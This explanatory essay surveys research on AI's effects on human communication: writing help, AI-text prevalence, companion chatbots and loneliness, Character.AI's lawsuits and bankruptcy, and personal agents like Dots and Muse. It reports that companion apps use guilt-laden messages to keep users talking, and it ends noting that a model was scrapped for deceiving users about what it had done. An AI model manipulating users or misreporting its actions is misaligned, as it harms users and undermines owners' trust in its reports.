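AI doesn't have to be very reliable to be useful for writing, because people can read a draft before they send it. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, used software to sort about a million conversations from 2024 and 2025 by topic. Writing made up 28 percent of messages. Requests to edit or criticise text the user supplied were the largest group, at 10.6 percent of all messages. Requests for help with personal messages and similar writing made up another 8 percent, translations 4.5 percent, and arguments or summaries 3.6 percent.

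Writing fell from 36 percent of messages in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later. But the total number of messages grew almost sixfold, so requests for help with writing grew about fourfold. The mix of uses also differs between chatbots. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, programming and mathematics made up 36 percent of conversations with Claude.

So far, AI mostly speeds up communication that people were already doing. Translation is the most likely exception, because someone who could never have afforded a translator can now write to a landlord in a language they don't speak. The usage data don't show how many translations are of this kind and how many only save time for people who would have managed without AI.

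### How much text comes from machines

Software often misjudges a single short text, but researchers can estimate the share of AI writing in a large collection, because language models favour certain words. If a share α of the texts comes from AI, a word should appear in this fraction of them:

(1 − α) × its frequency in human texts + α × its frequency in AI texts

Suppose a word appears in 1 percent of human texts and 6 percent of AI texts. If it appears in 2 percent of the texts in a new collection, then α, the share of AI texts in that collection, is 20 percent. Weixin Liang and colleagues applied this method to many words together in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). The table shows their estimates for late 2024.

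| Type of text | Size of the whole collection | Share written with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases | 537,413 | up to 24% |
| Complaints to a US consumer finance agency | 687,241 | 18% |
| United Nations press releases | 15,919 | 14% |
| Job adverts by small companies | 304 million (all companies) | just under 10% |

The shares jumped after ChatGPT's release and then levelled off during 2024. People may have stopped adopting AI for these texts, or newer models may produce text that is harder to recognise. The method also can't distinguish a press release that AI wrote from one it only polished.

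Newer estimates vary with the type of publication. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) ran a commercial detector on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and it flagged about 9 percent as at least partly AI-generated. They checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand and found disclosures of AI use in five. The marketing company Graphite found that about half of new articles on the web were mainly AI-generated by late 2024, but few of them appeared in Google's search results. Web pages are cheap to publish even if nobody reads them, so AI-generated articles probably make up a much smaller share of what people read.

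Faster writing can change what readers can infer from a text. On the job site Freelancer.com, a cover letter tailored to the job used to be a good sign that the applicant would do the work well, partly because it took effort to write. Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert found in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) that this stopped being true once applicants could use AI to write the letters. When they simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from letters, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation goes further than what has happened so far, but it gives good reason to think that easier drafting can affect who gets hired as well as save time.

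### Fast adoption and light use

By July 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, about 700 million people were using it each week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults. In the United States, Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed people aged 18 to 64 about generative AI, using the same questions government surveys once asked about computers. In August 2025, 54.6 percent used it. They put internet adoption at 30.1 percent three years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, and PC adoption at 19.7 percent three years after IBM's first model. In 2011, four years after the first iPhone, 35 percent of American adults had smartphones.

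AI has therefore spread faster than any of the three, but its users already had the devices and connections they needed.

Someone who asks AI one question a week also counts as one user, the same as someone who works with it all day. ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or fewer than four a day each. WhatsApp carried about 100 billion messages a day in 2020 for some two billion users, or about 50 each. The comparison is crude, because a request to ChatGPT can save an hour's work and a text message may say only "ok", but it suggests that AI was a small part of most users' communication. Bick and his co-authors found that people used generative AI in 5.7 percent of working hours, although more than half of them counted as users.

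These figures are more than a year old, and both the number of users and the amount of use have probably grown since.

### AI as company

When people talk to AI for company, a program takes the place of the other person, which would be a change in kind if it became common. Estimates of how common it is vary with the survey question. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, more than half of them at least a few times a month. But in a Pew Research Center survey published in February 2026, which asked teenagers what they used chatbots for, only 12 percent mentioned emotional support or advice and 16 percent casual conversation.

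Chatterji and colleagues classed 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages as about relationships or personal reflection, and 0.4 percent as games or role play. Anthropic (2025) found that 2.9 percent of conversations with Claude were emotional and that fewer than 0.5 percent involved companionship or role play. Still, 1.9 percent of ChatGPT's 18 billion weekly messages is about 340 million. People who mainly want company may also prefer specialised apps, which neither company's data include.

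Chatbots seem to make people feel less lonely for a while. In a week-long experiment described in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants rated their loneliness before and after each session with a companion chatbot, and their ratings were about a fifth lower afterwards. Participants underestimated how much the chatbot would help.

The relief from loneliness that chatbots offer may not last. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (2026), Li, Folk and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. One group texted a fellow student they didn't know, another chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot did no better than the journal, which surprised Li, according to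 UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026).

The two experiments are compatible, because one measured loneliness right after a chat and the other measured it over two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people feel better immediately after talking to AI. But new students are unusually likely to benefit from talking to a person, because they are looking for friends and the stranger they talked to was on the same campus. A housebound person of 80 has fewer alternatives and might get more from a chatbot.

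Other trials found little harm in a few weeks of use. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either talked every day to Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or played word games. After 21 days, the chatbot had made no significant difference to their social lives. Four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). This is evidence that companions aren't addictive for everyone, but the participants hadn't sought one out. The 2026 paper also describes an audit of six major companion apps. Five of them used manipulative messages, such as appeals to guilt, when a user tried to say goodbye, and these messages kept people talking longer.

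The largest trial, by Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025), measured dependence directly. They had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to personal or impersonal topics. These assignments mattered less than how much people chose to use it. The heaviest users were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and socialized less with other people. But nobody was assigned to heavy use, and there was no group without a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone lonelier. It also used GPT-4o and other models of that time, and newer ones may have different effects.

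### A year with Character.AI

Longer studies can follow people who chose their own chatbots, but they lack random assignment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a study in which Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Loneliness and chatbot use each predicted more of the other later. Folk told 404 Media that this suggests a feedback loop, but he wouldn't call it a spiral, since some other change in a person's life could cause both.

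Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to fictional characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described their chatbot at least partly as a companion rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

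The links are weak. People whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, which was in turn associated with well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower. By comparison, leaving Facebook for four weeks in 2018 improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with others in the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they were already seeing less of their friends. Nearly two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the follow-up survey, and they may have differed from those who did.

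Averages like these can hide severe harm to a few people. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had talked for months with one of its characters. Other families also sued, and several US states opened investigations. In November 2025 the company stopped letting people under 18 have open-ended chats, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. Because of the settlements, no court has decided whether the chatbot caused those deaths.

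Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company owed more than $50 million and blamed high development costs. State attorneys general told the court that it should address privacy and the protection of minors before any sale of the company's data. In December, a company called Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the service with a bid that Character.AI values at over $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million, so the whole bid comes to about $1.50 per account. The sale excludes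 the accounts of people under 18 and still needs court approval.

The service had millions of users when it failed, but its income from them didn't cover its costs. The bankruptcy is therefore poor evidence that people no longer want AI companions.

### Suggested replies and borrowed words

AI may also change how people treat each other in conversation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Communication Impacts Language and Social Relationships* (2023), Jess Hohenstein and colleagues asked 219 pairs of strangers to discuss a policy question through a messaging app. In some pairs, one or both people could tap short replies suggested by Google's software. These replies made up about 14 percent of messages in conversations where they were available, and people in those conversations sent about 10 percent more messages a minute.

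People rated their partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them when those partners used more suggested replies. But the more someone suspected a partner of using suggestions, the worse they rated that partner. The good effect probably came from the tone of the suggestions. In a second experiment with 299 pairs, Google's suggestions, which were mostly cheerful, made the whole conversation more positive, while negative suggestions did not.

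The finding about suspicion is less certain than the one about tone because the researchers could randomly assign the suggestions but not people's suspicions. Someone who dislikes a partner may look for a reason and decide that the partner is using AI. The suggestions were also only a few words long, much shorter than the text today's models can write.

People have trouble recognising AI-written text. In *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed* (2023), Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman showed 4,600 people short self-descriptions from dating, job and holiday-rental profiles. Participants picked out the AI-written ones 50 to 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. They took family details and first-person pronouns as signs of a human author, but AI can easily supply both. If people penalise writing they think comes from AI but can't recognise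 it, they will sometimes penalise people who wrote every word themselves. The experiments used models from before ChatGPT, and readers have had a lot of practice since.

People have started to use some of AI's vocabulary in speech. For *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Hiromu Yakura and colleagues transcribed academic talks on YouTube. In the 18 months after ChatGPT's release, speakers' use of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "adept", rose by up to 51 percent. Speakers might have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, so a later version of the study added more than 770,000 podcast episodes and found similar increases.

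Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek (2025) studied only unscripted conversation, using 22.1 million words from science and technology podcasts. Words that AI uses unusually often became moderately more common after 2022, while their ordinary synonyms showed no consistent change. The researchers don't claim to know that AI caused the increase, since some of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, which may have picked up the trend from its training data.

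The change in speech is small. If a word goes from two uses per million words to three, a listener hears it one extra time in about 110 hours of talk. Podcast hosts and academics also probably use chatbots more than most people. There is good evidence that AI can influence how people speak, but so far it has affected only a few rare words.

### OLIVER and the personal agents

Dots, from OpenAI, and Muse, from Meta, are AI agents that can write to other people for their owners. *The Computer as a Communication Device*, by Licklider and Taylor, described a program that would do the same 58 years earlier. They called it OLIVER, for "on-line interactive vicarious expediter and responder", in honour of the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge, who had the idea. They wrote that it would do more than a secretary, because "secretaries will have OLIVERS", and expected it to handle a very important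 part of each person's dealings with others online.

OpenAI launched Dots with its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026) says that a Dot learns its owner's preferences and ways of thinking from feedback. Three weeks earlier, Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent that people can message through WhatsApp. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Muse sends e-mails, fills in forms and negotiates for its owner. It can also call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026).

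| OLIVER in 1968 | Dots and Muse in 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Lives on the network | Each Dot has a computer in the cloud; each Muse user has a separate virtual machine | close |
| Takes notes, if told to, on what its owner does, reads and buys | A Dot with access to an inbox can notice that a recent purchase has become cheaper | close |
| Learns from experience in its owner's service | Dots learn from feedback | close |
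| Takes care of minor matters | Both handle e-mail, bookings and shopping | close |
| Knows what its owner will do for whom, and how urgently | A Dot can turn down a request that clashes with the calendar | partial |
| Knows who may see which files, and the employer's secrecy rules | The owner grants access, and a Dot asks before sensitive steps | partial |
| Knows friends from acquaintances, and whom its owner admires | Neither company advertises this | missing |

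The agents match OLIVER best as office assistants. They are weakest in their knowledge of people, which OLIVER would have needed most for communication. An agent can read from a calendar that Tuesday is full, but it must also work out whose invitations justify moving a meeting. Years of e-mails probably contain enough evidence for this, so the gap may be small in practice.

*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) describes how the journalist Casey Newton tried a Dot before its release. The Dot declined a radio show's request because Newton was busy, answered a bookkeeper's questions and drafted an email to a lawyer. Drafting the email is an old task done faster. Answering the bookkeeper comes closer to a change in kind, because she asked Newton and a program answered. Wealthy people have long had assistants who do this, so for them the change is mostly in the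 price.

Dots at first required a subscription starting at $100 a month. According to Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up*, Altman explained that they needed a lot of computing power and that a small launch would show how people used them. Nine weeks later, OpenAI added them to its $20 plan and credited improvements in efficiency. This is the kind of cost threshold that camera makers crossed around 2001, though OpenAI may also have lowered the price to compete with Muse, which is free.

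Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reports that Meta said in October that more than 10 million people had set up Muse accounts, and that Meta's other apps had 3.64 billion daily users. An account takes a few minutes to set up, and the number of accounts doesn't show how many people let Muse write to anyone. No trial has yet tested how these agents affect their owners' relationships, as trials have for companions, so the evidence is mostly company descriptions and short tests by journalists.

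Licklider and Taylor assumed that an OLIVER would work only for its owner. Meta plans to take a cut of purchases people make through Muse, which gives it a reason to prefer an agent that buys more. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* that Meta has promised to keep conversations with Muse away from its advertising business.

For now, owners of Dots have to approve every purchase. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, reports that OpenAI will soon give Dots their own e-mail addresses, so that people can copy one into a discussion and let it find a time that suits everyone. If everyone in the discussion had such an agent, the agents could agree on a time among themselves and nobody would need to read the messages. Owners would then depend on the agents' accounts of what they had agreed. The day before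 it launched Dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done.
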